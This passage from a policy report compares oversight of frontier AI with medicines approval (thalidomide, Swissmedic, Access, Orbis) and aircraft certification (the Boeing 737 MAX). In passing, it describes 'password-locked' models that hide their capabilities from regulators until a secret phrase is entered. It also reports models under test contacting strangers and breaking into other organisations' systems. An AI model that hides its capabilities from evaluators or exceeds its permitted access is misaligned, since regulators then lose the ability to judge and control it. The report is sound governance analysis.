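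The process is also slow. In April 2024 SC 42 planned a July 2025 publication date for the document that became Part 3, but by October it had postponed publication to July 2026. At the pace AISI estimated in February 2026, cyber capability would grow about 34-fold during a 24-month project. Any numerical limit that experts agreed on at the start could easily be out of date by publication.

Rules about method would probably last longer, and they could still change the results a great deal, as AISI found when it raised its token limits. A clause requiring developers to report results at several token limits would stop them from publishing only the results at the lowest limit. Experts could agree on this clause without deciding how much risk is acceptable.

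Direct testing can lead to changes much faster than a standard can. CEPA, a Washington think tank, reports in *Britain sets AI safety standards* that AISI found more than a dozen weaknesses in GPT-5 that could have let users develop biological weapons. All of them were fixed before OpenAI released the model in 2025. A standard would be more useful for making sure the next developer runs the same kind of test.

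### Why Europe has no standard for frontier models

The EU AI Act allows harmonised standards for general-purpose models, but by mid-2026 none existed, mainly because the European Commission had not yet asked for one. The Commission's *Standardisation request AI Act* concerns "high-risk" systems, which include some AI used in hiring and in medical devices. The Council of the EU's *Standards in support of AI Act* (2025), a presentation to member states, also describes JTC 21's standards as a way to meet the rules for high-risk systems.

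The Commission decided to try out its code of practice for general-purpose models before writing standards based on that experience. Bertuzzi (2025), in *EU’s wait-and-see approach leaves standards for AI models up in the air*, reported that companies might therefore lack legal certainty until at least 2030. There is a good case for waiting, since a standard written in 2024 would have predated both the summer's escapes and most of what AISI has learned about token limits. Until standards exist, however, signatories have to rely on a temporary document, and a developer that has not signed, such as Meta, has no agreed technical text to follow.

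JTC 21 would have struggled to take on the extra work anyway. Smith, the convenor of the ISO and IEC testing group, blames the committee's delays on the complexity of the subject, limited resources and the need for consensus among its many and varied members. In October 2025, the boards of CEN and CENELEC adopted what they called exceptional measures to have the key standards ready by the last quarter of 2026. CEN-CENELEC's *Update on CEN and CENELEC’s Decision to Accelerate the Development of Standards* (2025) says a small group of experts already active in the committee would finish six of the most delayed drafts.

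The boards also cut the number of stages before publication. The law firm CMS reports that several members of the technical committee warned this could undermine consensus. Small countries may have a vote but nobody in the drafting group, so having fewer chances to comment could also weaken their influence. The European Commission still has to review the finished standards before it can cite them.

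The AI Office therefore began enforcing the rules for frontier models in August 2026 with the Act and the code, but no standard. This leaves one possible route to influence unused for countries outside Europe. As the progress of ISO 42001 shows, a text that Canadian, Japanese or Indian experts helped to write can become a European one, but there is no comparable ISO text on frontier models for Europe to adopt.

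### Britain's commitment

Britain is trying to start such a text outside the formal bodies. On 22 September 2026, Prime Minister Andy Burnham told the UN General Assembly that Britain would use its 2027 presidency of the G20 group of large economies to seek "a single set of global principles and standards" for frontier AI. According to Hits Radio's *Burnham says AI safety should be an issue for governments*, he wanted the principles and standards to make development safe and give governments transparency and access.

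President Trump had told the same assembly hours earlier that the United States rejected any global scheme to control AI (Stan, 2026, *'Rise to this moment'*). G20 agreements depend on consensus, so any text the United States would accept will probably leave out binding limits on its companies. Burnham also faced criticism at home for not joining a separate initiative led by Norway and Finland and backed by more than 20 countries, including Germany, Canada and Ireland. Burnham said the G20 plan would bring such initiatives together.

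The AI Security Institute (AISI) set out its part in this on 12 October, the day after news that Washington had restored the institute's access to unreleased models. *Towards technical best practice for frontier AI development* (2026) argues that AI has advanced faster than several of the practices companies use to manage its risks, and that risks now appear earlier, while a model is still in development. AISI wants to work with developers and others on best practice that "could later inform formal technical standards", but says it is not seeking to mandate requirements for frontier developers.

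This is much less than Burnham's speech implied, but it is a sensible position for a body that needs the companies' permission to test their models. It also lets developers veto anything they dislike by not adopting it. OpenAI had published its own guidelines on training two weeks earlier. In *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training*, it argued that structured safety documentation should be required before any frontier training run using reinforcement learning continues. Its guidelines cover technical safeguards, operating practices and investigations of model misbehaviour. If AISI's best practice repeats what OpenAI already does, it could still influence slower companies, but it will not have changed OpenAI.

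British ministers have not ruled out legislation. In *Building a Safer, More Secure Britain in the age of AI*, a speech given on the same day as AISI's statement, Narayan (2026) promised to "legislate wherever necessary" and said that AISI would play a significant role in shaping technical standards. Narayan compared the present with 1833, when Britain appointed its first four factory inspectors because earlier laws to protect child workers had achieved little without anyone to enforce them. AISI has far more staff than that inspectorate did but, unlike the inspectors, has no legal powers.

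The government also wants to support AI verification, which the Cabinet Office's *Britain steps up national defences against growing AI risks* (2026) describes as checking claims about how AI systems have been developed, tested and assessed. It promised details in the following months. This builds on a September 2025 plan for a British market in independent AI checks, which the UK Parliament's *Roadmap to trusted third-party AI assurance* (2025) presents partly as a way to attract business. A good standard would give the firms doing these checks something definite to check.

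CEPA reports that OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, has called for a standard-setting forum led by the United States, and that Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind supports an American standards body. Herbie Bradley, who helped set up AISI, told CEPA he doubted any single outside evaluator could set global standards.

### Whether small countries gain

Small countries get posts in ISO and IEC that they could not expect in talks between governments and frontier developers. For 2025 to 2027, Irish experts convene two of SC 42's working groups, including the one responsible for 42001. Barbara Ritah Atim, an expert from Uganda, was the first editor of a report on how people and AI systems work together, though that report is a collection of use cases and places no requirements on anyone.

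There is no public evidence that a small country shaped a particular clause of an ISO, IEC or European standard that frontier developers follow. The closest case is ISO/IEC 42001, which Anthropic follows. A Canadian convened the working group that produced it, but Canada is not a small country, and a convenor's job is to get the members to agree, not to write the text.

Middle powers have had more success outside standards bodies. In October 2023, before the summit at Bletchley Park, Britain encouraged frontier developers to publish their safety policies, as the UK government's *Emerging processes for frontier AI safety* records. At the next summit, which Britain and South Korea hosted in Seoul in May 2024, 16 companies agreed to publish theirs. They also promised to set risk thresholds and not to develop or deploy a model if they could not keep its risks below them. A frontier model could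 fail to meet such a limit, but each company chooses its own thresholds.

According to METR's *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* (2025), four more companies had joined the Seoul commitment by December 2025, and 12 had published policies, including Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Meta and xAI. Anthropic had published its first policy in September 2023, before the British paper appeared, so Britain and South Korea helped to spread an existing practice. California and the EU have since written similar expectations into Senate Bill 53 and the code of practice, which gives the Seoul commitment more practical force over frontier developers than any standard SC 42 has published.

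## Medicines regulators: what approval power rests on

The companies that joined the Seoul commitment set their own risk thresholds, and no government has to agree before they release a model. Drug companies, by contrast, may not sell a new medicine in most countries until a regulator has approved it, and they have to supply the evidence themselves. For most middle powers, regulators in smaller countries are a more useful comparison than the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA), which people who want tighter control of frontier AI often cite. These regulators have legal powers similar to the FDA's, but companies can more easily do without their markets.

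### How a medicine gets approved

A company with a promising compound first studies its toxicity and the right dose. It then tests the compound on people in several phases of clinical trials, which can involve thousands of patients. *Certified Safe* (2024), a proposal for approving frontier models in a similar way, puts the total length of the trials at up to ten years. The FDA oversees the trials, but the company runs and pays for them.

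Each trial has an end point, the result researchers use to judge whether the drug works. A trial of a heart drug might compare the number of heart attacks over two years in patients who take the drug and patients who take a placebo. Choosing the end point before the trial stops the company from searching the results for something that happened to improve.

The company then submits its results and pays a fee. FDA's *Prescription Drug User Fee Amendments* lists a fee of $4,600,753 for an application with clinical data in the 2027 financial year. Two such fees would come close to CAISI's reported funding for all of 2026. FDA experts have six to ten months to investigate the company's data and arguments before deciding.

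One sentence in U.S. Congress' *P.L. 75–717* (1938) forbids anyone to put a new drug into interstate commerce without an approved application, so the company has to wait for the FDA's answer. After approval, the company must report harmful effects promptly, and the FDA can still recall the drug.

### Thalidomide and the power to refuse

American drug law grew out of disasters. In 1937 a company sold a liquid form of a drug for infections after checking only its flavour, appearance and smell. The liquid contained a poison used in antifreeze, and more than 100 people died. The following year Congress required companies to give the FDA evidence that a new drug was safe. But if the FDA did not object within 60 days, the company could start selling the drug.

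In 1960 Frances Kelsey, a new medical officer at the FDA, received an application for thalidomide, a sedative that doctors widely prescribed for morning sickness. Canada and 20 European and African countries had already approved it, according to Clarke's *50 Years*. Kelsey refused to approve it because she thought the company's data were incomplete. The company sent more material and kept pressing, but she kept refusing. Global Health NOW reports that the company withdrew its application in late 1961, once it was clear the drug caused severe birth defects.

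Discover's *The Heroine of the FDA* reports that more than 10,000 children in 46 countries were affected. The estimated 17 cases in the United States occurred because doctors had handed out samples for investigation and some mothers had obtained the drug abroad.

Kelsey only had to show that the evidence for thalidomide was inadequate for the law to bar its sale. She did not test the drug or discover its harms. Researchers in Germany and Australia linked it to birth defects about a year after the first refusal, according to FDA's *Frances Oldham Kelsey*. AISI has a much harder job because it has to find a danger itself, and the developer can release the model anyway, as OpenAI did with GPT-6 Astra.

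Legal power did not help countries whose regulators had accepted the same drug. A regulator also needs staff who recognise weak evidence and managers who support them when a company complains.

Congress responded in 1962 with the Kefauver-Harris amendments. Companies now had to prove that a drug was effective as well as safe, using well-controlled trials. The FDA got 180 days instead of 60 to review an application, and a drug was no longer approved automatically if the agency failed to respond in time.

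### Where the power comes from

The ban on sale makes delay expensive for the company. If the FDA asks for another trial, the company earns nothing from the drug in the United States until it completes the trial. A frontier developer that receives a similar request from AISI can still launch on schedule.

Who benefits from uncertainty depends on who bears the burden of proof. When the FDA can't tell whether a drug is safe, the drug stays off the market. AISI could not tell whether Claude Mythos Preview would get past good defences, but that uncertainty placed no legal obligation on Anthropic, which chose to restrict the model.

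A drug company loses enormous sales if the United States refuses to approve its drug, but very little if a small country does. Market size also determines whether a frontier developer would obey a small country's testing law or leave.

Medicines regulators also have power because companies must return to them for approval of each new drug. Daniel Carpenter, who has written a history of the FDA, and Carson Ezell examined the case for similar regulation of AI in *An FDA for AI* (2024). In a passage that *Certified Safe* quotes, they point out that drug companies make more profit from new products than old ones. Even a rich company will therefore behave well towards a regulator that has to authorise its next drug. Frontier developers would have the same incentive, because rivals overtake their models within months.

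Doctors and insurers also make approval stronger. The AI Now Institute, an American research group often critical of the AI industry, notes that they have acted as a second line of defence when the FDA's own review was too weak. Doctors have a professional duty to their patients, and no comparable profession stands between a frontier model and its users.

### How long small markets wait

Switzerland publishes some of the best figures on how companies treat a small market. *Benchmarking 2025* (2026), a study by the Swiss regulator, Swissmedic, and the country's drug industry associations, covers the 40 medicines with new active substances that Switzerland approved in 2025. For those that Swissmedic could match with American records, companies applied in Switzerland a median of 405 days after applying to the FDA, and Swiss approval came a median of 485 days after American approval.

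Most of that wait arose because companies applied later in Switzerland. The FDA took a median of 266 days to approve a drug, and Swissmedic took 386 days for drugs submitted to the American, European and Swiss regulators. If companies had applied in both countries on the same day, Swiss approval would have followed American approval by about 120 days. Instead, a typical company applied in Switzerland several months after receiving American approval.

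The filing gap was 323 days in 2024, so it seems to be growing. But the 2024 figure is based on company-supplied data for 15 drugs and the 2025 figure on data from public databases for 36, so the change of method may explain some of the increase.

These figures leave out medicines that companies never submitted. *An international comparative analysis of public reimbursement of orphan drugs* found that companies had sought Canadian approval for fewer than two-thirds of the rare-disease treatments that the EU had approved. It suggests Canada's small population as one reason, but did not test this. Switzerland and Canada are also rich, and patients in poorer countries often wait years longer.

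### Reliance and shared review

Smaller regulators can approve medicines faster by using other regulators' work. *Strengthening the Use of International Collaborative Regulatory Assessments and Regulatory Alignment* (Skerritt, Mayer and Francer, 2025) distinguishes reliance, in which a regulator gives another's assessment significant weight but makes its own decision, from recognition, in which it accepts the other regulator's decision. Many countries use reliance, but only a few, including Mexico and Britain, use recognition. One British recognition route takes 60 days, but it excludes the first medicine of any new type.

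A regulator has to know whose assessments it can trust. The World Health Organization rates national medicines regulators on a four-level maturity scale and lists those that others can rely on. The first three it listed, in October 2023, were the regulators of South Korea, Singapore and Switzerland, so a regulator doesn't need a large market to be listed. AI testing has no equivalent, although the European Commission plans to propose criteria for qualified evaluators.

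Reliance reduces a regulator's work, but approval still takes months. Swissmedic approved new substances in a median of 307 days under its reliance procedure and 480 days under its standard one. Swissmedic used 175 of the 307 days, and the companies used the rest. These are calendar days, so they only roughly indicate how much staff time the procedure saved.

A regulator that relies on another's assessment has to wait until it is finished. The Access Consortium, in which Australia, Britain, Canada, Singapore and Switzerland review medicines together, avoids this wait. A company sends the same file to each member it chooses. One regulator usually reviews each main part of the file, such as the manufacturing data or the clinical trials, and the others check its work. They send the company a single list of questions, and then each country makes its own decision. By the end of 2023, members had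 approved 60 new substances this way.

The Swiss figures for 2025 show the difference:

| Swiss procedure | Days from application to approval | Days between US and Swiss applications | Days between US and Swiss approvals |
|---|---|---|---|
| All procedures | 392 | 405 | 485 |
| Reliance | 307 | 460 | 601 |
| Access Consortium | 395 | 79 | 128 |

The figures are medians, and the comparisons with the United States for reliance and Access each cover only eight drugs. Still, reliance had the shortest review and the longest wait. Companies probably use reliance for drugs they had planned to submit late anyway, so the procedure itself may not cause the delay.

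Project Orbis, which the FDA started with Australia and Canada in May 2019, does something similar for cancer drugs. Brazil, Britain, Israel, Singapore and Switzerland have since joined. In the closest form of cooperation, the company applies to the FDA and its partners at about the same time, and the partners attend the FDA's review meetings. In the most common form, the company usually applies to the partner after the FDA has approved the drug, and the partner receives the FDA's information but does not attend its meetings.

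The three founding countries gave their first joint approval on 17 September 2019, to a drug combination for advanced endometrial cancer, according to *Regulatory Reform Outcomes and Accelerated Regulatory Pathways for New Prescription Medicines*. By September 2024 the FDA had approved 101 cancer medicines through Orbis, and at least one partner had approved 88 of them. About a third of Orbis approvals were for new substances, and most of the others extended the use of existing drugs.

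Skerritt and colleagues report how much time both schemes saved. At least one of them worked for the drug company Eli Lilly, which gains from faster approvals, but the figures come from the Centre for Innovation in Regulatory Science, an independent body in London.

| Country | Access: application earlier by | Access: review shorter by | Orbis: application earlier by | Orbis: review shorter by |
|---|---|---|---|---|
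| Australia | 374 days | 27 days | 395 days | 23 days longer |
| Canada | 272 days | 5 days | 165 days | 77 days |
| Singapore | 347 days | 86 days | 39 days | 94 days |
| Switzerland | 257 days | 102 days | 233 days | 120 days |

The main benefit in most cases was that companies applied sooner. A company would rather send five regulators one file and answer one list of questions than make five separate applications. Selection probably explains some of the effect, because companies choose which drugs to send through Access, and Orbis takes only drugs that already qualify for the FDA's faster review.

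Cooperation works less well when members add their own demands. Some Access members ask for much more manufacturing data than others, and companies respond by leaving those countries out or not using Access at all. The system was also too slow for Covid-19 medicines, although members exchanged information about them.

Under Orbis, the FDA shares its assessments of cancer drugs with foreign regulators while it is still reviewing them, and each country makes its own decision. Its reviews of Orbis drugs took 215 days, compared with 240 for other cancer drugs, so the extra coordination evidently did not slow it down much. For frontier AI models, by contrast, the executive order of June 2026 gives American agencies an exclusive first look.

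### The Zelnorm case

A small regulator can sometimes affect a much larger market. In 2007 the Swiss company Novartis was selling Zelnorm, a drug for constipation and irritable bowel syndrome, in the United States. According to FDAnews' *Novartis Withdraws Constipation Drug in the U.S*, the Swiss regulator asked the company for more information about heart attacks and similar events, and Novartis responded by analysing 29 short clinical trials.

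PharmaTimes' *FDA tells Novartis to stop selling IBS drug Zelnorm* reported that serious heart and circulation problems had occurred in 13 of 11,614 patients who took Zelnorm (about one in 900) and one of 7,031 who took a placebo. With only one placebo case, the true difference is very uncertain, and all the affected patients already had heart disease or risk factors. But the drug treated a condition that does not kill people, and the FDA concluded that for most patients the benefits no longer outweighed the risks. Novartis agreed on 29 March to stop selling it in the United States.

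Hospital Pharmacy Europe's *Swiss regulators urge Zelmac withdrawal* describes Swissmedic as following the Americans, although Swissmedic had originally requested the analysis. It had influence because it asked a good question and could press Novartis for an answer, since it controlled the drug's licence in Switzerland. Novartis may also have paid particular attention to Swissmedic as its home regulator, so a Kenyan regulator asking the same question might not have got the same answer.

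Nobody seems to have counted how often this happens, and one case is too few for an estimate. Shared reviews may make it more common but harder to see. If a Singaporean reviewer finds a problem in an Access application, the question goes to the company on behalf of every participating regulator, so any change to the label may seem to come from all of them.

### How far frontier models resemble medicines

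A medicine trial tests one substance for a stated use, at a stated dose, in a particular group of patients. A frontier model has no single use, and its developer rarely makes a claim as specific as "this reduces heart attacks". The AI Now Institute therefore thinks it is much harder to establish whether an AI system works. Testers also have to allow for deliberate misuse, because people seeking weapons advice from a model will keep changing their approach.

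Unlike a medicine, a model may also behave differently when it is being tested. *Certified Safe* describes "password-locked" models, which imitate a weaker model until somebody enters a secret phrase. A dishonest developer could give the regulator the locked version. The paper compares this with Volkswagen, which fitted 11 million vehicles with devices that reduced emissions only during laboratory tests.

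Medicines change little after approval. *Advancing Trustworthy AI in Healthcare Through Meta-Research* (2026) contrasts their stable chemical composition with AI systems, which change through updates, retraining and new surroundings. Medicines regulators do handle some changes, however. In 2025 Swissmedic approved 109 new uses of medicines, compared with 40 new substances, and each new use needed its own application. A regulator could likewise require a new application for a major model update. For smaller changes, *Certified Safe* proposes that developers notify the regulator and rerun a sample of tests while the model stays on sale.

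The time a review takes is a bigger difficulty. At the growth rate in AISI's February 2026 estimate, AI models' cyber capability would grow about 3.6-fold during a typical 266-day FDA review, and more than tenfold during the 485 days that Switzerland waits for a typical new medicine. Small countries now often get a new model on the same day as everyone else, because the developer does not have to apply to each of them. A country that demanded its own approval could lose that same-day access.

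Medicines and AI models can both cause harm before they are sold. Thalidomide samples that doctors gave out before approval harmed some American children. Drug trials also carry risks, but mostly for people who have agreed to take part. In July 2026, however, AI models under test approached strangers and broke into other organisations' systems. A developer can also use a model internally for months without selling it. A regulator that acts only at the point of sale would miss both testing and internal use.

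Several proposals would therefore begin oversight earlier. *Certified Safe* would require developers to get permission before training any model above a computing threshold, and to agree the safety tests with the regulator during training. *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI* (2025) would start with advance notice of large training runs, then require risk assessments and perhaps, later, approval. In *Previewing the Debate Over Frontier AI Regulation*, Lorica (2026) is generally cautious about new rules but finds it more practical to test internal models before they help to build their successors, and asks who would set the criteria.

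That question has no good answer yet. Carpenter and Ezell argue that approval works with "large samples and well-defined risks", which frontier AI does not fit. For Zelnorm, for example, Novartis could draw on data from more than 18,000 patients to investigate a harm affecting about one in 900. When AISI first tested Mythos Preview, it had ten attempts at its hardest completed cyber range, and it was measuring a capability several steps removed from any injury. Medicines regulators have also had a century to learn which harms to look for.

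*Certified Safe* says the list of safety requirements may be the most serious obstacle to its proposal. Regulators might overlook a danger that nobody has experienced, or two dangers might combine in a way that separate tests do not detect. Public tests also become too easy within a few years. The paper suggests regulators might manage without precise probabilities by requiring developers to reduce risks as far as is reasonably practicable.

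The lack of agreed measures can also be an argument for requiring approval. The AI Now Institute (2024) notes that there were many disputes over what counted as evidence for medicines, and that the FDA's demands pushed companies to invest in research and documentation. On this view, companies learned to measure drugs properly partly because they could not sell them otherwise. The argument supports requiring developers to produce evidence, but it does not show that a regulator could already set a sensible pass mark. The Institute draws lessons from the FDA but rejects it as a road map.

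### Whether the United States will create an FDA for AI

A small country can rely on a foreign medicines regulator only because one exists. The United States, where most frontier developers are based, came close to discussing a similar regulator for AI in 2026. On 6 May, Kevin Hassett, a senior White House economic adviser, said that models should go through a process and be released once "proven safe, just like an FDA drug", according to Bloomberg Government's *White House Prepares Order to Boost AI Security, Hassett Says* (2026).

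The executive order of 2 June, by contrast, includes a clause stating that nothing in it authorises mandatory licensing or preclearance of AI models, as Just Security's *Trump Drew the Right Map for AI Oversight* (2026) highlights. By July the debate had moved towards a regulator modelled on FINRA, the industry-funded body that oversees American stockbrokers, according to the Council on Foreign Relations' *The U.S. Is About to Design an AI Regulator*. In October the computer scientist Geoffrey Hinton still wanted an FDA-style system, according to Shibu's *The ‘Godfather of AI’ Wants an FDA-Style Approval Process* (2026).

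The Cato Institute (2026), a libertarian think tank, objects that an AI regulator with this power would probably punish companies the government disliked. In June, the government shut down Anthropic's two best models over what the company considered a minor flaw, which gives the objection some support. But the government did this without an approval system, and a law with published criteria and a right of appeal might have restrained it.

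Political trouble at a large regulator also affects the countries that depend on it. Pharmaceutical Technology describes mass layoffs, leadership changes, review delays and accusations of politicisation at the FDA in 2025. A country that relied on a single American AI regulator would face similar risks, which is a reason to keep some testing capacity of its own.

### What a country without a veto can use

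A government that cannot forbid the sale of a model can still refuse to buy it. When buying, it can put the burden of proof on the supplier, as Japan's check sheets partly do. If a health ministry finds the safety evidence inadequate, it can refuse without first identifying a flaw, as Kelsey did. The developer loses only that contract, so refusal would work best if several governments asked for the same evidence.

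The Access model would also suit the AI institutes. Four of its five members, all but Switzerland, already belong to the Network. One institute could test a model's cyber skills while another tested its safeguards, and the rest could check their work and draw their own conclusions. A developer might prefer one joint request to five separate ones. But drug companies accept shared review because they need approval from every country where they want to sell. Frontier developers need no such approval, so the institutes would have to offer them something else, such as useful findings or less duplicated work.

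To rely on one another's results, they would also need to see the full reports. Even medicines regulators struggle to get these. Skerritt and colleagues write that countries mostly rely on the EU's regulator, partly because unredacted FDA reports are hard to get. The AI Office has to protect the confidential information it obtains from developers, and American officials reportedly told CAISI to pause its public reports in June. An institute in Chile could do little with the result that a model had passed a test without seeing the tasks, the token limits or the failures.

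The Zelnorm case suggests that sending a well-chosen question to a body that can act on the answer is a less demanding way to have influence. A Kenyan institute that found a public model helping with a local type of fraud could report it to the AI Office, which can require the developer to supply information. Without the licensing power that backed Swissmedic's question, the institute would have to do more of the work itself by recording the prompts, repeating the test and showing that the problem also affected people in Europe.

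Countries can also look for harm after release without anyone's permission. The German and Australian researchers who connected thalidomide with birth defects needed patients and careful records. A country where millions of people use a frontier model already has the equivalent of the patients. It could collect reports from banks, hospitals and the police, and might notice a pattern that a short test before release had missed.

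## Aircraft certification and the Boeing 737 MAX

Aviation regulators depend on one another even more than medicines regulators do. Until 2019, most countries let their airlines fly a new Boeing largely because the US Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) had approved it. Two Boeing 737 MAX aircraft crashed within five months, killing 346 people. Many foreign regulators grounded the 737 MAX before the FAA did, and some later demanded changes that the FAA had not required. These regulators had far more power over Boeing than any AI institute has over a frontier developer, but they used most of it only after the second crash.

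### How countries approve an aircraft

A new airliner needs a type certificate, an aviation authority's finding that the design meets its safety rules. The manufacturer applies to its home authority, which is the FAA for Boeing, the European Union Aviation Safety Agency (EASA) for Airbus, and ANAC for Brazil's Embraer. The manufacturer and the authority agree on which rules apply and what evidence will show that the design meets them. The manufacturer then spends several years running analyses and flight tests for the authority to review.

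Before airlines elsewhere can use the aircraft, their authorities have to accept the design, a step called validation. Bilateral agreements, such as the 2011 agreement between the United States and the EU, shorten this step. The second authority concentrates on new features and on points where its rules differ, and mostly accepts the first authority's findings on the rest. Countries with few aviation engineers often accept the whole certificate.

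Authorities had good reasons for such light checks. A full second review would have cost a great deal and mostly repeated the first. Authorities had harmonised many of their rules, and each wanted the others to accept its own manufacturers' aircraft quickly. AviationPros' *International Regulator Report Slams Boeing, FAA Over 737 Max Design and Approval* describes the FAA's "long-established primacy" among regulators. The safety record was also excellent. Airliners had averaged one fatal crash for every 2.5 to 3 million flights over five years, according to *Boeing 737 MAX Flight Control System* (2019), the report of the Joint Authorities Technical Review, an international team that examined the MAX after the crashes.

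Like most aviation authorities, the FAA authorises some of a manufacturer's employees to examine designs on its behalf. Boeing's authorised organisation had about 1,500 people, while the FAA office that supervised it had 45, including 24 engineers. The FAA initially let Boeing accept about 40 per cent of the MAX's certification plans. By November 2016, four months before the aircraft's approval, it had delegated 79 of 91 plans, according to *The Design, Development & Certification of the Boeing 737 MAX* (2020), an investigation by the Democratic staff of the House Transportation Committee. The international team found signs of undue pressure on the Boeing employees who did this work. Foreign authorities that accepted the FAA's findings were therefore often accepting findings made by Boeing employees.

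The MAX also had a lighter review because it was not a wholly new design. The FAA had first certified the 737 in 1967, and the MAX was the aircraft's twelfth derivative. Under the Changed Product Rule, a manufacturer must reassess only what it has changed and whatever the change affects. This works for separate changes but can miss how old and new parts interact. The MAX's angle-of-attack sensors, which measure the angle between the wings and the oncoming air, were the same as on the previous 737, so they fell outside the reassessment. In both crashes, one of these sensors fed false data to new software.

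### What the FAA knew about MCAS

The MAX's engines differed from those of earlier 737s in size and position. According to the FAA's *737 Technical Advisory Board Final Report* (2022), Boeing added the Maneuvering Characteristics Augmentation System (MCAS) to make the aircraft handle like its predecessors. When a sensor indicated that the nose was too high, MCAS moved the horizontal stabiliser, the small wing at the tail, to push the nose down without any command from the pilots.

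The aircraft had two sensors, but the original MCAS used only one at a time. The House Transportation Committee's *Aircraft Certification Reform and Accountability Act Fact Sheet* (2020) says this broke an FAA requirement. But a February 2019 draft by an FAA office that reviewed MCAS after the first crash found no breach of the rules. If the office was right, an aircraft could meet the rules and still be dangerous.

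Boeing assumed that pilots would respond to a malfunction within four seconds, by which time MCAS would have moved the stabiliser just over one degree. In a 2012 simulator test, one of Boeing's test pilots took more than ten seconds to respond and judged the result "catastrophic". Boeing repeatedly mentioned this test in internal documents but never told the FAA about it, because no rule specifically required it to.

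The FAA knew that MCAS existed, but in June 2013 a group of Boeing employees agreed to describe it outside the company as an addition to Speed Trim, an older system. They feared that calling it new would lead to more certification work and pilot training. They also planned a presentation to EASA consistent with this description. Boeing later told the House Transportation Committee that it had repeatedly disclosed MCAS to regulators by name and called it new. The committee accepts that Boeing disclosed the system, but objects to how the company played down its importance.

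Boeing then made MCAS more powerful. It had designed the system for unusual high-speed turns, but flight tests showed that the MAX also needed it at low speeds. On 30 March 2016, two senior managers approved a version that could act at those speeds. About three hours later, Boeing's chief technical pilot for the 737 asked the FAA to remove MCAS from the pilots' manual. An FAA official who did not know about the redesign agreed. The committee could not establish whether the pilot knew about the redesign.

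FAA engineers had to piece together information about MCAS from several documents, some of which Boeing had not updated. The Joint Authorities Technical Review concluded that the FAA was "not completely unaware" of the system but could not easily see its implications. It thought fuller FAA involvement would probably have produced a safer design. The FAA wrote 88 issue papers, which record questions that need special attention, but none was specifically about MCAS.

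### What other regulators noticed before the crashes

EASA and Canada's regulator, Transport Canada, did their own validation work on the MAX. EASA noticed that in some conditions the electric trim switches might not be enough, and pilots would have to turn a wheel by hand to move the stabiliser. It accepted the design because such conditions were rare and training would cover them. There is no public sign that either authority recognised what MCAS could do if one sensor was faulty.

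In October 2017, Brazil's regulator, ANAC, sent a three-person team to Miami to evaluate the training for pilots moving from the previous 737 to the MAX. According to ANAC, the evaluation it published in January 2018, nine months before the first crash, specifically called for training on MCAS, and airlines had to show evidence of the training before they could fly the aircraft in Brazil. A year before ANAC published its evaluation, Boeing had asked the FAA to remove MCAS from the American tables of differences between the two aircraft.

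However, ANAC may not have understood the danger. Boeing proposed the Brazilian tables of differences, and ANAC validated them, so the mention of MCAS may have come from Boeing. A revised version of ANAC's *Operational Evaluation Report* (2021) lists "Added MCAS" among dozens of other changes and records no effect on handling or pilot procedures. It assigns the item to Level B, training that pilots can complete through lectures or a computer course. The 2018 version may have been worded differently. Brazil's requirement gave its pilots information that many other pilots lacked, but there is no evidence that it led Boeing to change MCAS or other countries to add the training.

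### The two crashes

On 28 October 2018, a newly fitted sensor on a Lion Air MAX in Indonesia gave false readings, and MCAS began pushing the nose down. A third pilot who happened to be in the cockpit told the crew to cut the electric power to the stabiliser, and they landed safely. The captain reported several warnings afterwards but did not mention that the crew had cut the power. The next day, a different crew flew the same aircraft as Flight 610. MCAS pushed the nose down more than 20 times before the aircraft crashed into the Java Sea, killing all 189 people on board.

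On 7 November, the FAA ordered airlines to add instructions for an uncontrolled stabiliser to the flight manual. It did not mention MCAS in the order, and Boeing described the system to airlines three days later. In December, the FAA estimated that without a fix, the MAX fleet could suffer about 15 fatal crashes over its lifetime. It let the aircraft keep flying while Boeing revised the software.

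On 10 March 2019, a sensor on Ethiopian Airlines Flight 302 began giving false readings soon after take-off. MCAS activated four times, and the aircraft crashed within six minutes, killing all 157 people on board.

Investigators disagreed about whether the pilots contributed to the second crash. According to Aviation Week's *Ethiopian-Led 737 MAX Probe Ignores Human Factors Issues*, the Ethiopian investigators linked every contributing factor to Boeing. American and French investigators generally accepted the Ethiopian analysis of MCAS but thought that pilot training and performance were also key factors.

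The Joint Authorities Technical Review pointed out that Boeing's assumption that pilots would react quickly made no allowance for differences in national licensing. Major American carriers can hire only pilots with 1,500 flying hours, while some countries require only a commercial licence for co-pilots. The Ethiopian co-pilot had 207 hours on 737s. Regulators in Ethiopia and Indonesia were better placed than Boeing's test pilots to know how their own crews might react, much as members of the Network know how people use AI in their own languages.

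### Four days in March 2019

China was the first country to ground the MAX after the Ethiopian crash. The FAA held out for two more days.

| Date | Other countries and airlines | United States |
|---|---|---|
| 10 March | Flight 302 crashes in Ethiopia | No restriction |
| 11 March | China grounds the MAX, followed by Indonesia; Brazil's only operator, Gol, stops flying it voluntarily | The FAA tells other authorities that the MAX can keep flying |
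| 12 March | Regulators in Singapore, Australia, Malaysia, Oman, Britain, France, Germany and Ireland ground it, and EASA suspends it across the EU | At 6.10 pm, the FAA says it has no basis for a grounding |
| 13 March | Canada grounds it, citing satellite data; Brazil publishes its own suspension | The FAA grounds it at 3 pm |

The FAA changed its mind after new evidence arrived. On the morning of 13 March, Boeing showed officials how closely the flight paths of the two aircraft matched. Investigators in Ethiopia had also found a part showing that the wing flaps were retracted, and MCAS works only when the flaps are retracted. Ali Bahrami, the FAA's head of safety, told the committee that he then went to the agency's acting head and said they needed to ground the fleet. The FAA also cited newly refined satellite data.

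Other regulators probably had no better evidence than the FAA on 11 and 12 March. The FAA wanted evidence of a common fault before it would ground the aircraft, while the other regulators wanted reassurance before they would let it fly. Frances Kelsey had taken much the same approach as those regulators when the company's data on thalidomide were incomplete.

It is hard to tell how much the foreign groundings influenced the FAA. The agency said it grounded the MAX because of the new data, and Bahrami's testimony supports this. But the agency was also increasingly isolated. Only 74 of the 387 MAX aircraft in service belonged to American airlines, so foreign regulators could stop much of the fleet whatever the FAA decided.

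### The joint review

That spring, the FAA set up the Joint Authorities Technical Review, chaired by Christopher Hart, a former head of the US accident investigation board. The other 28 members came from the FAA, NASA and the aviation authorities of Australia, Brazil, Canada, China, the EU, Indonesia, Japan, Singapore and the United Arab Emirates. None of the FAA members had worked on certifying the MAX. Singapore and the Emirates took part even though neither makes large airliners.

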